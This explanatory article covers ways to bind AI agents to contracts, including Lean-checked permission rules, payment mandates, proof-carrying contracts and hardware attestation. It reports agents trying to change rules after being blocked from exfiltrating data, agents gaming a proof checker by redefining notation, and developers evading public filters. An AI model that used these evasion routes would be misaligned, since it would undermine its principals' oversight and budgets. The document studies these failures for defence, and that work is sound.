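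The system is written in Lean, and many of these properties are machine-checked theorems about the code that runs. Eisenach and colleagues list what each theorem does not cover. They prove that a file tool cannot name a path outside the agent's folders, but the proof covers only the text of the path, so the running system has to catch links that lead outside those folders. Another theorem shows that the system issues tokens only for permissions the agent has been granted, but they rely on the build process to stop anyone from forging a token.

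Restrictions take up human attention or prevent the agent from completing some tasks. L3M lets an agent act freely when the system can undo the action or a token has already limited its reach. For riskier actions, the agent must first discuss the request with a reviewer, a second model that has no tools. The two may find a safer way to do the same work, and if they don't, a human decides. For example, the agent might be able to pay a listed hotel within budget without review, but it would probably need review to email an unfamiliar address.

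A second test by Wu and colleagues shows how a rule can stop an agent from completing tasks. They told Kimi k2.5 to take confidential data from a company's internal network and send it over the internet. Under one axiom, a session that had read confidential data could never connect to the public internet again. The agent read the data, then tried to reconnect and to change the rules, and gave up after 12 rounds. The same axiom would stop the agency's agent from booking a hotel online once it had read the family's passport, even if the booking was harmless. The agency would have to book the hotels first or have a separate agent book them.

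In the transfer test, the solver blocked no legitimate requests. But the researchers counted a sequence as legitimate only if it satisfied all the constraints, so the test could not show whether the rules were too strict. A family would want to know how many ordinary trips the agent can still arrange under the rules.

### Certificates that hide private data

If the agency runs the checker, the family must trust the agency's claim that an action passed. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes attaching to each action a short certificate that any recipient can check without trusting the agent, seeing its code or repeating the computation.

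The method first turns the rules into arithmetic, with 0 for true and any positive number for false. The statement "x equals y" becomes (x − y)², which is 0 only when x and y are equal. "And" becomes addition and "or" becomes multiplication. Since no part can be negative, a sum is 0 only if every part is 0.

Suppose the family allows payments to payee number 7, a hotel, and number 12, the consulate. If p is the payee, s the amount already spent, a the new payment and T the new total, the rules become

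(p − 7)² × (p − 12)² + (s + a − T)² + r,

where r is 0 if T is at most 2,000 and 1 otherwise. A payment of 260 euros to payee 7 after spending 900 gives a total of 1,160, and all three parts are 0. If the agent tries to pay payee number 9, the first part is 4 × 9 = 36, so the action is invalid.

A cryptographic proof system can then produce a short proof that some set of private values makes the formula equal 0, without revealing those values. The certificate contains this proof, the action, an identifier for the rules, any public data and the details needed to check the proof. The family's bank could demand a certificate before releasing 260 euros. The bank would see the payee and the amount but not what the agent had bought before.

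The proof shows that suitable private values exist, but it doesn't show that they are the true ones. An agency that had spent 1,900 euros could enter 0. The public data therefore has to tie the private values to something the agency cannot invent, such as a digital fingerprint of the account records signed by the bank that holds them.

Gabbay notes that a certificate does not show that the rules were well chosen or that the software translating them into arithmetic is free of bugs. The paper is a proposal and leaves some tasks for later, including measuring how long the proofs take to produce. A certificate adds little for a payment that the bank can check itself, but it would be more useful where the rule depends on data that the other side must not see.

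### Certifying the record afterwards

Some disputes arise only after the trip, when the family wants to know what the agent actually did. Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, certify the record of a finished job. Their system separates the model, which proposes actions, from three other components. A gateway allows or refuses each action, an effector carries out the allowed ones, and a recorder writes everything down. The system issues a certificate only if the record is well formed and passes five checks:

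1. The job began under a valid contract, meaning a written grant of permissions that had not expired or been revoked.
2. Every action with an effect has a signed approval from the gateway that covers it.
3. No effect follows from a refused action.
4. Each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, so nobody can alter, remove or reorder entries unnoticed.
5. The inputs and software versions match those stored for replaying the job.

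Rhodes and Kang prove that if a bad job gets a certificate, somebody has broken the cryptography or the system has failed in one of three ways: an effect went unrecorded, an action depended on an undeclared input, or the recorder's clock went wrong. To prevent unrecorded effects, only the effector holds the passwords needed to act, and it must wait for the recorder to confirm an entry before acting. An employee who also knows the hotel booking password could make a booking that never appears in the record.

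The proof also assumes that the gateway's and recorder's signing keys are safe. That is reasonable for a company monitoring its own agent. But if the agency holds both keys, it can sign a false record. The family would then need an independent company to run the gateway and recorder, or hardware attestation showing which software holds the keys.

In a prototype on one machine, recording and checking added about 2.7 milliseconds per job, raising the time for a single action from 4.1 to 6.8 milliseconds. This delay is negligible for an agent that waits seconds for a language model. The prototype rejected all the altered records and unapproved actions that the researchers injected, as its design guarantees.

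A reliable record makes contracts easier to enforce, because a smaller side payment can deter a breach that is sure to be detected. This helps only with breaches that the record reveals, which would not include a commission paid to the agency outside the system. A certified job can also be harmful if the contract allowed harmful actions.

### Signed payment mandates

Payment companies already have a version of permission rules that does not depend on the agency's checker. It uses mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may buy or pay. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out a mandate format that began at Google. Standardisation continues at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*.

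If the family is present, it approves the exact purchase. If it wants the agent to buy later on its own, it signs an open mandate, which sets limits and names the agent's cryptographic key. The family signs on a screen run by ordinary software, not a language model. Once the agent finds a suitable room, the hotel signs the exact offer. The agent then signs a closed mandate for that offer and sends both mandates together.

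Different companies check the two kinds of mandate. The hotel receives a checkout mandate, which covers what the agent is buying, and the companies that handle the payment receive a payment mandate, which covers the money. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines rules much like those in the specification above, including a list of allowed payees, a total budget and a range of payment dates. One sample mandate allows a single named merchant and up to $200, and expires after an hour.

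A valid checkout mandate shows the hotel that the family authorised the holder of this key to make such a purchase, that the offer meets the relevant limits, and that nobody has changed the offer since the hotel signed it. AP2 requires the agent to reveal only the limits needed for this check, so the hotel need not learn what else the family would have accepted. In a dispute, the mandates and signed receipts can show what each side approved.

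A mandate mainly assures sellers that the buyer's agent has permission. The hotel does not learn which model the agent runs on or whether the family will like the room. The mandate also protects the family's money, because the payment companies can refuse anything outside the limits. But as PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) points out, someone who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000 has approved a budget, but not every choice the agent makes. The standard it describes records the terms an agent accepted and pauses riskier choices until a person approves them.

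Version 0.2 of the protocol also does not yet specify how one shopping agent can pass a mandate to another, such as when the family's agent hires the agency's agent. The family could instead name the agency's key directly in the mandate.

Total budgets are a weak point because somebody has to keep the running total. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of an agent allowed to spend $300 a month on groceries. Its first three purchases may be fine and the fourth may exceed the limit, even though the card is still valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. In September, EMVCo (2026), which manages technical standards for payment cards, published a draft framework for a shared record that companies could consult before, during and after a payment. The draft was open for comment, and a specification might follow.

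Several standards coexist, and PYMNTS predicts in *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) that no single one will win. Some are meant to work together. For example, Mastercard designed its Verifiable Intent specification to be compatible with AP2, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*. But the head of the FIDO Alliance wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that there is still no settled way to confirm who is behind an agent's transaction.

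### Harmful sequences and duties to act

A series of permitted actions can still do harm. Suppose the agent has spent 1,160 euros and pays Hotel Alba another 790 for a better room. The total is 1,950, within the limit. But the consulate's 80-euro fee would now exceed the limit, so the checker blocks the payment and the family doesn't get its visa. A rule reserving 80 euros for the consulate would have prevented this, but someone had to foresee the need for it.

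An agent can also leak information in pieces. A rule that blocks any message containing the full passport number would miss an agent that puts half of it in a booking reference and the other half in a note about breakfast. A rule against sending anything after reading the passport would stop this, but it would also block harmless messages.

Refusals also cannot make an agent do anything. If the agency has promised to apply for the visa by 15 June, an agent that does nothing breaks none of the payment rules. Computer scientists distinguish safety properties (something bad never happens) from liveness properties (something good eventually happens). A checker that can only block actions can enforce the first kind but not the second. Mandates have the same limitation. AP2 gives the example of an order to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. The mandate allows the agent to buy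 them, but if the agent misses the price drop, there is no payment to refuse.

A deadline makes a duty easier to check. On 10 June, while there is still time to apply, a separate program could look for a receipt from the consulate and alert the family if there is none. If the documents are ready, the program could submit them itself. For duties that only the agent can perform, the family could keep part of the fee in escrow until the receipt arrives, which would give the agency a reason to make sure its agent acts.

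## Proof-carrying code and proof-carrying contracts

A permission checker decides for itself whether an action obeys the rules, so the rules must be simple enough for software to evaluate. Another approach requires whoever wants the action carried out to supply a proof that it is safe, so the other side only has to check the proof. Researchers developed this approach in the 1990s for computers that run programs written by strangers.

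### Proofs attached to programs

Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, described how a host computer can safely run a program whose author nobody trusts. The method has four steps:

1. The host's owner publishes safety rules.
2. A fixed procedure turns the program and the rules into a logical statement. If the statement is true, the program obeys the rules.
3. The author finds a proof of the statement and attaches it to the program.
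4. The host derives the statement again from the program it received and checks the proof against it. If the proof is valid, the program runs without further checks.

If someone alters the program in transit, the host will usually derive a different statement from it, and the attached proof will fail. If the proof still passes, the altered program is safe too. A digital signature gives less assurance because it shows only who wrote the program, and that person may have been careless or dishonest.

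The properties researchers proved at the time were modest. Necula's main example is a short machine-level program that adds up the numbers in a list. The proof shows that it reads only valid memory locations and that its result is an integer. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, had already applied the method to packet filters, which are small programs that pick out the network messages an application wants. They run inside the core of the operating system, where a faulty program can do a lot of damage. Necula and Lee proved that four filters used only the memory they were allowed to and always finished. They did not prove that the filters picked the right messages, so a filter that rejected every message would also have passed.

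The proof checker, about five pages of C code, took between 0.8 and 2.4 milliseconds per filter. The filters then ran about ten times faster than equivalent ones in a standard system that checked memory accesses as they happened. Finding the proofs was harder. Software found them in 5 to 10 seconds for the filters, which had no loops. For a routine with a loop, the researchers had to write by hand a fact that stays true on every pass through the loop, and they considered this the main obstacle to automating the method.

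The family cannot ask for such a proof about the agency's agent, because nobody can yet prove much about a large language model. Ciliberto and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring a proof about each action rather than about the program that chooses it.

### What the agent has to prove

Under a proof-carrying contract, the agency's agent runs inside a program called the Airlock, which is its only way to act on anything the contract covers. The Airlock also holds the passport and a fee of 300 euros for the agency. The agent attaches a proof to every tool call, and the Airlock carries out the call only if a proof checker accepts the proof. Anyone may host the Airlock, as long as both sides can use remote attestation to confirm which software is running.

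The method uses four definitions:

- **State (s):** the records that matter to the contract. Here they are the money committed so far, the bookings, the hotel ratings, who has received the passport and whether the consulate has granted the visa.
- **Constraint (C):** what must be true of the state at every moment while the contract runs. Commitments may not exceed 2,000 euros, only the consulate may receive the passport, and every booked hotel must have a recorded rating of at least 7.
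- **Tool model (D):** a description of what a tool can do. D(i, s, s′) means that if the tool starts in state s with input i, state s′ may occur at some point during the call. The model includes failures, half-finished steps and changes that other people cause in the meantime.
- **View (v):** the part of the state that the agent can see. The travel contract hides the passport's contents.

The Airlock uses these to write the statement that the agent must prove, called the obligation. For a call with input i, when the agent sees v, the obligation is

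for every active state s with View(s) = v and C(s):
∃s′ D(i, s, s′) and ∀s′ (D(i, s, s′) → C(s′)).

In every state that matches what the agent sees and satisfies the constraint, the model must cover the call, and every effect the model allows must keep the constraint true. A state is active while the contract is running.

Suppose the agent has committed 900 euros and wants to book a second night for at most m euros, including fees. According to the model, the total either stays at 900, if the booking fails, or rises to 900 + m. The agent therefore has to prove that 900 + m ≤ 2,000, which is possible only if m is at most 1,100. It also has to prove that the hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7. Even a very capable agent cannot produce a proof for a booking at 1,101 euros or for a hotel without a rating, because none exists.

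What the agent can prove depends on what it can see. If the view hid the running total, the agent would have to allow for a state in which 2,000 euros were already committed, so it could never prove that a new booking was safe.

The obligation requires the model to cover the call because a statement about every effect is true when there are no effects. Suppose the model describes bookings only for nights 1 to 3, and the agent asks for night 9. The model then allows no effects, so "every modelled effect keeps the constraint" is true even though the model doesn't describe what the booking would do. Requiring at least one modelled effect blocks such calls.

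This requirement also provides a way to release the fee. The model for the tool that pays the agency covers only states in which the job is complete, meaning that all three nights are booked and the consulate has granted the visa. The agent therefore has to prove this before it can use the tool.

### When a proof is better than a rule

Ciliberto and colleagues compare the obligation with a rule that caps each night at 600 euros. The rule keeps a three-night trip within budget, but it forbids a first night at 900 euros followed by two at 500, even though they cost only 1,900 in total. The obligation allows all three bookings. The researchers prove that no safe rule using the same view and models can allow a call whose obligation is false, so in that sense the method restricts the agent no more than necessary.

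In this example, though, a permission rule that keeps a running total would allow the same bookings without requiring proofs. Proofs become useful when it is hard to determine whether an action satisfies a constraint but easy to check a proof that it does. For example, the family might require that the agent always have some way to finish the trip within budget, at prices that hotels have guaranteed. With many hotels and conditions, finding such a plan could take a long search, but checking one takes a few additions. This constraint would stop the agent from spending so much on a better room that it could no longer pay the visa fee.

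### The travel contract in use

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the contract with an agent that tries to favour its owner. A language model that both sides chose in advance, called the expert, rates the hotels. These are the main requests:

| Request | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Book the Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission, for 260 euros | Rejected: no qualifying rating on record |
| Ask the expert to rate the Belvedere | Rating of 5 |
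| Ask again | The recorded 5 |
| Ask the expert to rate the Aurora | Rating of 8 |
| Book the Aurora for night 1 at 900 euros | Accepted: 900 euros committed |
| Download emails | Accepted: one asks for the passport at an unfamiliar address |
| Send the passport to that address | Rejected: not an approved recipient |
| Collect the fee | Rejected: the visa is still pending |
| Collect the fee after the visa arrives and all three nights are booked | Accepted: 300 euros go to the agency |

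The passport request fails because the agent would have to prove that the consulate is still the only recipient, which would be false. The Airlock does not have to detect that the email is a trick or that the agent prefers the Belvedere. The agent also cannot copy the passport into another message, because it never receives the contents.

The final payment also protects the agency. Once the agent has proved that the job is complete, the Airlock pays the fee without the family's approval, so the family cannot withhold it.

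### Delays and the control step

The situation may change while the agent is looking for a proof, so the agent specifies which numbered view the proof is based on and how many control steps it allows for. A control step is an operation that the Airlock runs by itself between the agent's calls. If the agent allows for n control steps, it must prove that the call is safe in every state that up to n steps could produce. The proof expires if more than n steps have passed.

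It also expires if another of the agent's calls has run since the view, so the agent cannot use the same total to justify two bookings.

The control step also starts the contract, but only if the fee is in place, the constraint is satisfied and enough time remains before the deadline. It then checks the state regularly and waits, corrects a problem or closes the contract. In the travel deal, it closes the contract and refunds the fee if the consulate refuses the visa or if waiting longer could mean missing the 30-day deadline.

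Some contracts must reserve money for an orderly ending. In another of the researchers' examples, an agent rents cloud computers within a fixed budget. Suppose the budget is 100 euros, the machines cost 2 euros a minute, and shutting them down takes five minutes. The constraint must keep 10 euros in reserve for the shutdown. If the control step runs once a minute, it can put off the shutdown only while the bill is at most 88 euros, since another minute and the shutdown could add 12.

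Like permission rules, the contract cannot make an agent apply for a visa, but it ensures that an agent that does nothing is not paid.

### Why the constraint holds for any agent

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the constraint holds at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent submits. The agent may be careless, under a fraudster's control or built to cheat. The theorem rests on four assumptions:

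1. **Sound checking:** the proof checker accepts only proofs of true statements.
2. **Coverage:** each tool model includes every state that can really occur while the tool runs.
3. **Safe control:** the control step starts the contract only in a state that satisfies the constraint, and never breaks the constraint afterwards.
4. **Faithful execution:** the Airlock follows its published procedure. It runs one operation at a time, records the state after each, and carries out exactly the call that the agent proved safe.

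The proof is by induction on the operations. The contract starts in a state that satisfies the constraint, by assumption 3. Suppose the constraint has held so far and another operation begins. If it is a control step, it keeps the constraint, also by assumption 3. If it is one of the agent's calls, the checker has accepted a proof, so the obligation is true by assumption 1. By assumption 4, the actual state is one of those the obligation covers, even after a delay. Every modelled effect therefore keeps the constraint, and by assumption 2 there are no other effects. In either case, the next operation begins in a state that satisfies the constraint.

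The argument does not depend on how the agent chose its requests. If the agency switches to a cheaper model, the guarantee still holds, but a clean record of test bookings made with the old model would no longer apply.

A sound checker is of little use if an agent can change what it checks. Ciliberto and colleagues cite work by Paglieri and colleagues (2026) in which agents exploited changes to notation in a system that accepted Lean proofs. An agent could define a shorthand that turns the obligation it must prove into the word "True", which is trivial to prove. The Airlock therefore builds the obligation itself, in a form the agent's notation cannot affect. The two sides can also require several independent checkers to accept each proof, so that an invalid proof is rejected as long as one checker is sound.

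### When the models or records are wrong

Coverage is harder to guarantee because someone has to describe everything a tool might do. Suppose the booking tool loses its connection, tries again and makes the same booking twice. If the model of the tool allows for only one booking, an agent with 900 euros committed can prove that a 600-euro room brings the total to at most 1,500. The real total would be 2,100, so the family would be over budget even though every proof was valid.

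Even a complete model describes the Airlock's records, and the family cares about its bank account. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore add a further assumption, fidelity, which requires the records to remain a correct description of the world. For payments, they show how to meet it. Before the Airlock asks a payment company to authorise up to 260 euros, it reserves 260 euros in a ledger. For every payment, the following must then hold:

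amount charged ≤ limit authorised ≤ amount reserved.

Adding up all the payments shows that the total charged is at most the total reserved, which the constraint keeps within 2,000 euros. This also holds for charges that arrive after the contract closes, provided nobody can authorise new payments. If the Airlock recorded payments only when receipts arrived, the agent could spend the same money twice in the meantime.

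The payment company has to enforce the limits. If it lets hotels exceed them by 10%, the real total could reach 2,200 euros while the ledger shows 2,000, so the Airlock would have to reserve the extra 10% as well. Similarly, the record can show that a hotel issued a confirmation, but it can't stop the hotel from cancelling the booking later.

Other researchers who use Lean describe the same gap. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) separates what the proof checker establishes from the assumptions needed to apply those results to a running system. *PerMIT* (2026), which uses Lean to verify protections for agents' memories, notes that its proofs do not show that the software in use matches the verified model.

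Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that before signing, the two sides list every remaining assumption, the evidence for it and who will answer for it if it fails. The payment company might answer for its limits and the hotel for its rooms. To avoid repeating this work for each contract, developers could package a tool with its model, its proofs and the conditions it relies on, so that one payment package could serve contracts with different budgets. Anyone combining packages would still have to check that they do not interfere with each other.

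### Terms that miss the intention

A contract can also work exactly as written and still fail the family. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match. Adequacy is the assumption that the terms provide the protection the parties want. A proof can show that the terms imply another precise statement, such as "the hotels charge at most 2,000 euros in total", but the family has to judge whether that statement covers everything they care about.

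The travel contract has several gaps of this kind. Its formal goal requires a booking for each of the three nights, but it doesn't require the hotels to be in the same city or the rooms to be large enough for the family. The contract also lets the agent book all the rooms before applying for the visa. If the consulate then refuses, the family gets its 300-euro fee back but may still owe the hotels up to 2,000 euros.

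The contract also doesn't stop the agency from favouring its partners. The Belvedere failed because its rating was 5. If its rating had been 7, the agent could have booked it even if another hotel was cheaper and had a rating of 9. An agent that looks for the highest commission the contract allows will tend to find places where the terms are weaker than the family intended.

The family could add terms, but it would have to think of them first. Ciliberto and colleagues propose using AI agents to turn people's wishes into formal terms and explain those terms in ordinary language. The agents would also search for useless results that still satisfy the terms. For example, an agent might show the family a trip with three hotels in three countries and ask if it is acceptable. The researchers have not tested this idea.

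*KAPPA* (2026), which uses language models and Lean to check proofs in statistics papers, addresses a related problem. Lean can check a formal proof, but not whether the formal statement matches the one in the paper, so separate agents review each statement before any proof is attempted. On three papers with known errors, the system found every published error. However, these agents have a printed theorem to check against, whereas a family may never have written down that it wants all its hotels in one city.

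### A language model as the judge of quality

Some terms, such as "a good hotel", can't be defined by a formula. The contract appoints an expert to judge them, and both sides fix the expert's model and prompt when they sign. The expert rates hotels from photos and reviews, and the contract treats its recorded rating as true. The agent can then prove that a hotel has a rating of at least 7, but not that the hotel deserves it.

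A hotel could write its description to impress the expert, or the agency could select flattering photos. A repeated query about the same hotel with the same evidence returns the recorded rating, but new evidence might produce a different rating. Suppose each new set of photos has a 20% chance of earning a mediocre hotel a 7. An agent that may submit ten sets has an 89% chance of getting a 7 at least once.

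Ciliberto and colleagues recommend testing the expert on borderline and misleading examples, specifying what evidence it receives, and limiting repeated attempts. They acknowledge that these measures still need to be tested. The contract should also state what happens if the chosen model is unavailable, as it sometimes was in Glass's experiment.

### Actions and leaks outside the Airlock

Like a permission checker, the Airlock controls only what passes through it. If the agent also knows the family's credit card number and can reach the internet directly, it could spend 500 euros without supplying a proof, and the ledger would not show the payment. Adding such spending to the tool models would not solve the problem, because every call would then count as possibly breaking the budget. The agent could never prove any call safe, so it could do nothing useful.

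The guarantee therefore also requires isolation: the agent can affect the outside world only through the Airlock. The Airlock keeps the passwords and runs the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment with no network access of its own. Isolation lets developers examine how each tool behaves without an agent present and draw conclusions that hold for every agent.

An agent may still need one outside connection, to the company that runs its language model. That company receives whatever the agent sends to the model, even if every tool call has a valid proof. Hiding the passport's contents from the agent helps, but the consulate might quote the passport number in an email that the agent downloads. The family can accept the company as a recipient or require the model to run on a protected machine.

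The contract also protects only the copy of the passport that the Airlock holds. If the family emailed a scan to the agency for an earlier trip, the agency could forward that copy to anyone.

### What researchers have built and measured

Ciliberto and colleagues have published the definitions and machine-checked proofs in Lean, and code for the Airlock. The session with the Belvedere and the Aurora is an illustration with simplified proofs, not a recorded test. The researchers have not measured how often agents can find the required proofs, how long this takes or how many jobs they complete. They note that a test must count completed jobs as well as violations, because an Airlock that rejected everything would also satisfy the constraint.

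Routine proofs will probably not be the main difficulty. The booking proofs need only simple arithmetic and a check of the recorded ratings, and language models have become much better at finding formal proofs. Proofs for more demanding constraints could be harder to find. No general procedure can decide every statement the parties might write, and a proof that arrives too late is useless. An agent that cannot find a proof has to choose another action, even if the first one was safe.

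The closest measurements come from *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that uses Lean to enforce permission rules. Lean checks the proofs once, when someone builds the rules, so the agent does not have to supply any. The researchers tested the system on five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. In a set of customer-service tasks, agents without the system made at least 33 forbidden calls that took effect. With the system, no forbidden calls took effect. When it explained its refusals, the share of tasks completed fell from 72.7% to 70.9%, which was not a significant change.

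In a second test, the agents could read data but not change anything. This restriction cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed from 53.1% to 12.5%, since many of those tasks required changes.

Sankar and colleagues also used Lean to search for permitted alternatives to calls that the system had rejected because of a wrong value, such as an amount that was too large. Lean found an alternative and proved that the rules allowed it in 88 of 252 cases, typically within 2 milliseconds. This suggests that software can find simple proofs about tool calls quickly, although the search ran on recorded calls and was not part of the working system.

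*Type-Checked Compliance* (2026), which proposes Lean checks for financial agents, cites a faster average of 5 microseconds per check. This figure is less relevant because it covers evaluating access rules that someone had already written and excludes the time needed to find a proof.

The theory so far covers one agent working under one contract. If the agency's agent hired another agent to deal with the consulate, the second agent would need to be bound as well. Ciliberto and colleagues leave such subcontracts, and cases where several agents share the same resources, to a later paper.

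## Hardware that attests which software is running

The Airlock protects the family only if its host runs it. A dishonest host could run a lookalike that skips the proof check. Similarly, the agency could disclose one booking program and run another, or put a good model through 3,000 tests and then deploy a cheaper one. In each case, the family needs to know that the software handling its trip is the same software it read or tested.

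### How remote attestation works

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from all other software, including the operating system of the cloud company that owns the machine. Many designs also encrypt its memory (Sakurai 2026, *TEE Anchor*). The owner can still switch the machine off, but should not be able to read or change what runs inside.

Remote attestation lets someone far away check what that is. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe a procedure that would work like this in the travel deal:

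1. When the agency loads a program into the environment, the hardware calculates a fingerprint m of its code. Any change to the code gives a different fingerprint.
2. The program receives the family's request x and produces a reply r. It also calculates d = Hash(x, r), a fingerprint of the two together.
3. The hardware puts m and d into a report and signs it with a key that the agency cannot read. A certificate from the hardware's maker or the cloud company vouches for this key.
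4. The family checks the signature and the certificate. It calculates the fingerprint of the published code and compares it with m, then calculates Hash(x, r) from its own copies of the request and the reply and compares that with d.

If everything matches, the published program gave this reply to this request. If the agency changes a price in the reply from 260 euros to 360, d no longer matches. The family can rely on d only if the published code calculates it correctly. Somebody the family trusts has to read that code, because a program that let the agency type in its own d would also have a valid fingerprint.

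A report can also be genuine but old. The agency could run the right program on Monday, save the report and switch programs on Tuesday. To keep the agency from reusing an old report, the family sends a new random number with each request, and the report must include it.

Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tested these checks on an emulated security chip, so the experiment covered the procedure but not real hardware. The checker accepted a fresh report from the right setup. It detected a changed model fingerprint, an old report sent in answer to a new random number, and a false record of the agent's action attached to a genuine report. Sokolov compares an operator's own records to an aircraft crew's logbook, and attestation to a flight recorder sealed by the manufacturer.

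### Proving that a safety filter ran

Publishing all of an agent's code would reveal its instructions and methods. Jin and colleagues therefore designed a system that proves only that a particular guardrail ran. A guardrail is a filter that checks an agent's messages or tool calls.

The hardware measures a published wrapper program, which contains the filter and its settings and runs everything the agent receives or sends through the filter. The developer loads the agent afterwards as a secret input, so the report identifies the filter but reveals nothing about the agent. The agency could use this to prove that a published filter had checked every reply, while keeping its instructions about partner hotels secret.

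The researchers built the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, running on GPT-5.1 in a protected environment on Amazon's cloud service. Its two filters were Llama Guard 3, a model that flags unsafe content, and Loki, which checks factual claims by searching the web. The researchers then tampered with a line of the filter's code (10 trials), a byte of the report (100 trials) or the reply shown to the user (100 trials), and the check detected every change.

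Each step took 25% to 38% longer in the protected environment:

| Step | Ordinary server | Protected environment | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 29.7% |
| Reply to a message from a collection on toxic content | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38.0% |
| Loki fact check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 27.8% |
| Reply to a factual question | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 24.8% |

Times varied widely from one message to the next, so the percentages are rough. Producing a report took another 0.1 seconds, and checking one took 5 milliseconds. The server cost 19.2 cents an hour, 18.5 times the 1.04 cents for a small ordinary one, because the environment has to hold the whole system in memory. That comes to about $140 a month, which a travel agency could spread over many bookings.

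A valid report shows that the filter ran, but not that it works well. In the tests, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe content, and the rest would have passed with a valid proof that the filter had checked it. Only 59% of what it flagged was unsafe. Its F1 score, which combines these two percentages and would be 1 for a perfect filter, was 0.56.

A dishonest developer could deliberately evade the filter by testing messages on a private copy until one gets through, since the filter is public. The agent, whose code is secret, also runs in the same environment as the filter, so a flaw in the wrapper might let the agent run commands that bypass the filter. Jin and colleagues suggest allowing the developer to add only text instructions, which cannot run as code. They also warn against advertising the system as proof of safety.

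Another gap in the experiment is that the agent reached both GPT-5.1 and Llama Guard through outside services, and the attestation report does not cover the weights those services use. The published code shows which services the agent calls, and the code can check that it has reached the genuine ones. But if the service running Llama Guard replaced it with a cheaper filter, the attestation report would still be valid.

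Running the model itself on protected hardware would close this gap, because the hardware could then measure the weights too. For a closed model, the company that owns it would have to agree. *Conditional Recall* cites a benchmark in which the protection on Nvidia's Hopper chips reduced performance by at most 7%.

### Having run, continuing to run and behaving well

A valid attestation report shows that certain software ran, but not that it will keep running or that it behaves well.

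*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) illustrates the problem of continuity with a simulation of organisations whose agents send each other requests. Before acting on a request, the receiving organisation compared the calling agent's model, tools and instructions with an approved list. Without this check, every attempt to swap the model succeeded, and attacks that replaced the agent's instructions failed only 27% of the time, when the model itself refused. With the check, both attacks always failed. But the check ran only once, when a request first arrived, and did not cover agents that the request reached later. It also compared values inside a single program, without signed hardware reports.

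Even if the family asked for a fresh report with every reply, Jin and colleagues' system would not reveal a change to the agent, because the hardware measures only the wrapper. The agency could add a line about partner hotels between two replies, and both reports would be valid. The same problem arises with any measured program that accepts updates from its operator, so the family needs to know whether the published code allows such updates.

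A stronger method is to make the agreed program the only one that can do the job. The family can encrypt the passport so that only a program with the right fingerprint can read it, and the payment company can give the payment key only to that program. If the agency switches programs, the new one can't read the passport and doesn't have the key. The agency can still turn the machine off, as Chan and colleagues pointed out about agents with modified weights. The passport then stays secret, but nobody applies for the visa, so the family would still want to hold back the fee.

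Attestation shows which software is running, but evidence that the software will behave well has to come from elsewhere. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) notes that a certificate for a running process doesn't guarantee what the process will do next. For the Airlock, the evidence is a mathematical proof about its procedure, and attestation shows that the proof applies to the program in use. For a language model, the evidence may be only a record of tests. Attestation can show that the running model is the one that passed them, but a model with a hidden backdoor would get an equally valid attestation report.

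### Committing to forget

Attested software can commit to forgetting something, a promise that people cannot reliably keep. *Conditional Recall* applies this to a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described. A buyer wants to inspect information before paying for it, but once they have inspected it, they have it and no longer need to pay.

Suppose sellers offer the family tips about unadvertised fares. One tip in four would save the family 200 euros, and the rest are useless to it, so the family would pay at most 50 euros for a tip it has not seen. If finding a useful tip costs a seller 80 euros, sellers of useful tips lose money and leave. The family then expects only useless tips and pays nothing.

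If the family's agent can commit to forgetting, they can trade as follows:

1. The agent runs in a trusted execution environment. The seller checks a report showing that the program will either buy the tip or delete it.
2. The family pays 100 euros into escrow.
3. The seller encrypts the tip so that only this program can read it.
4. The agent compares the tip with the family's travel dates.
5. If the tip is useful, the program passes it to the family and the seller gets the 100 euros. The family gains 100 euros and the seller 20.
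6. If the tip is useless, the program deletes it and produces a report of the deletion. Only then does the family get its money back.

The deletion must come before the refund, because otherwise the family could keep both the money and the tip. *Conditional Recall* illustrates this with a spy who sells a list of names and a pill that erases memories. The buyer pays first and gets the money back only after taking the pill. The buyer can also require the seller to take it, so that the seller cannot sell the list again.

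Deletion has to cover every copy of the tip, and an outside model service may keep one if the agent sends the tip there. Even from a refusal, the family learns that the tip did not suit its dates. Repeated inspections could gradually reveal the tip, so the program would have to limit how often a buyer can look. *Conditional Recall* works out the theory but only sketches how hardware would enforce it.

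Forgetting can also replace a commitment about prices. Suppose a hotel offers the same guest an airport transfer on two days. The guest values both transfers equally, and the hotel knows only that this value is between 0 and 100 euros, with every amount equally likely. If the guest buys on the first day, a hotel that remembers this will charge more on the second. The guest expects this, so is more reluctant to buy on the first day.

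In equilibrium, the hotel charges 30 euros on the first day. Guests who value a transfer at 60 euros or more buy it, and pay 60 euros on the second day. The others wait, and the price stays at 30 euros. A guest with a value of exactly 60 euros gains 30 euros either way. The hotel earns 90 euros from the 40% of guests who buy twice and 30 euros from the 30% who buy once, for an average of

0.4 × 90 + 0.3 × 30 = 45 euros.

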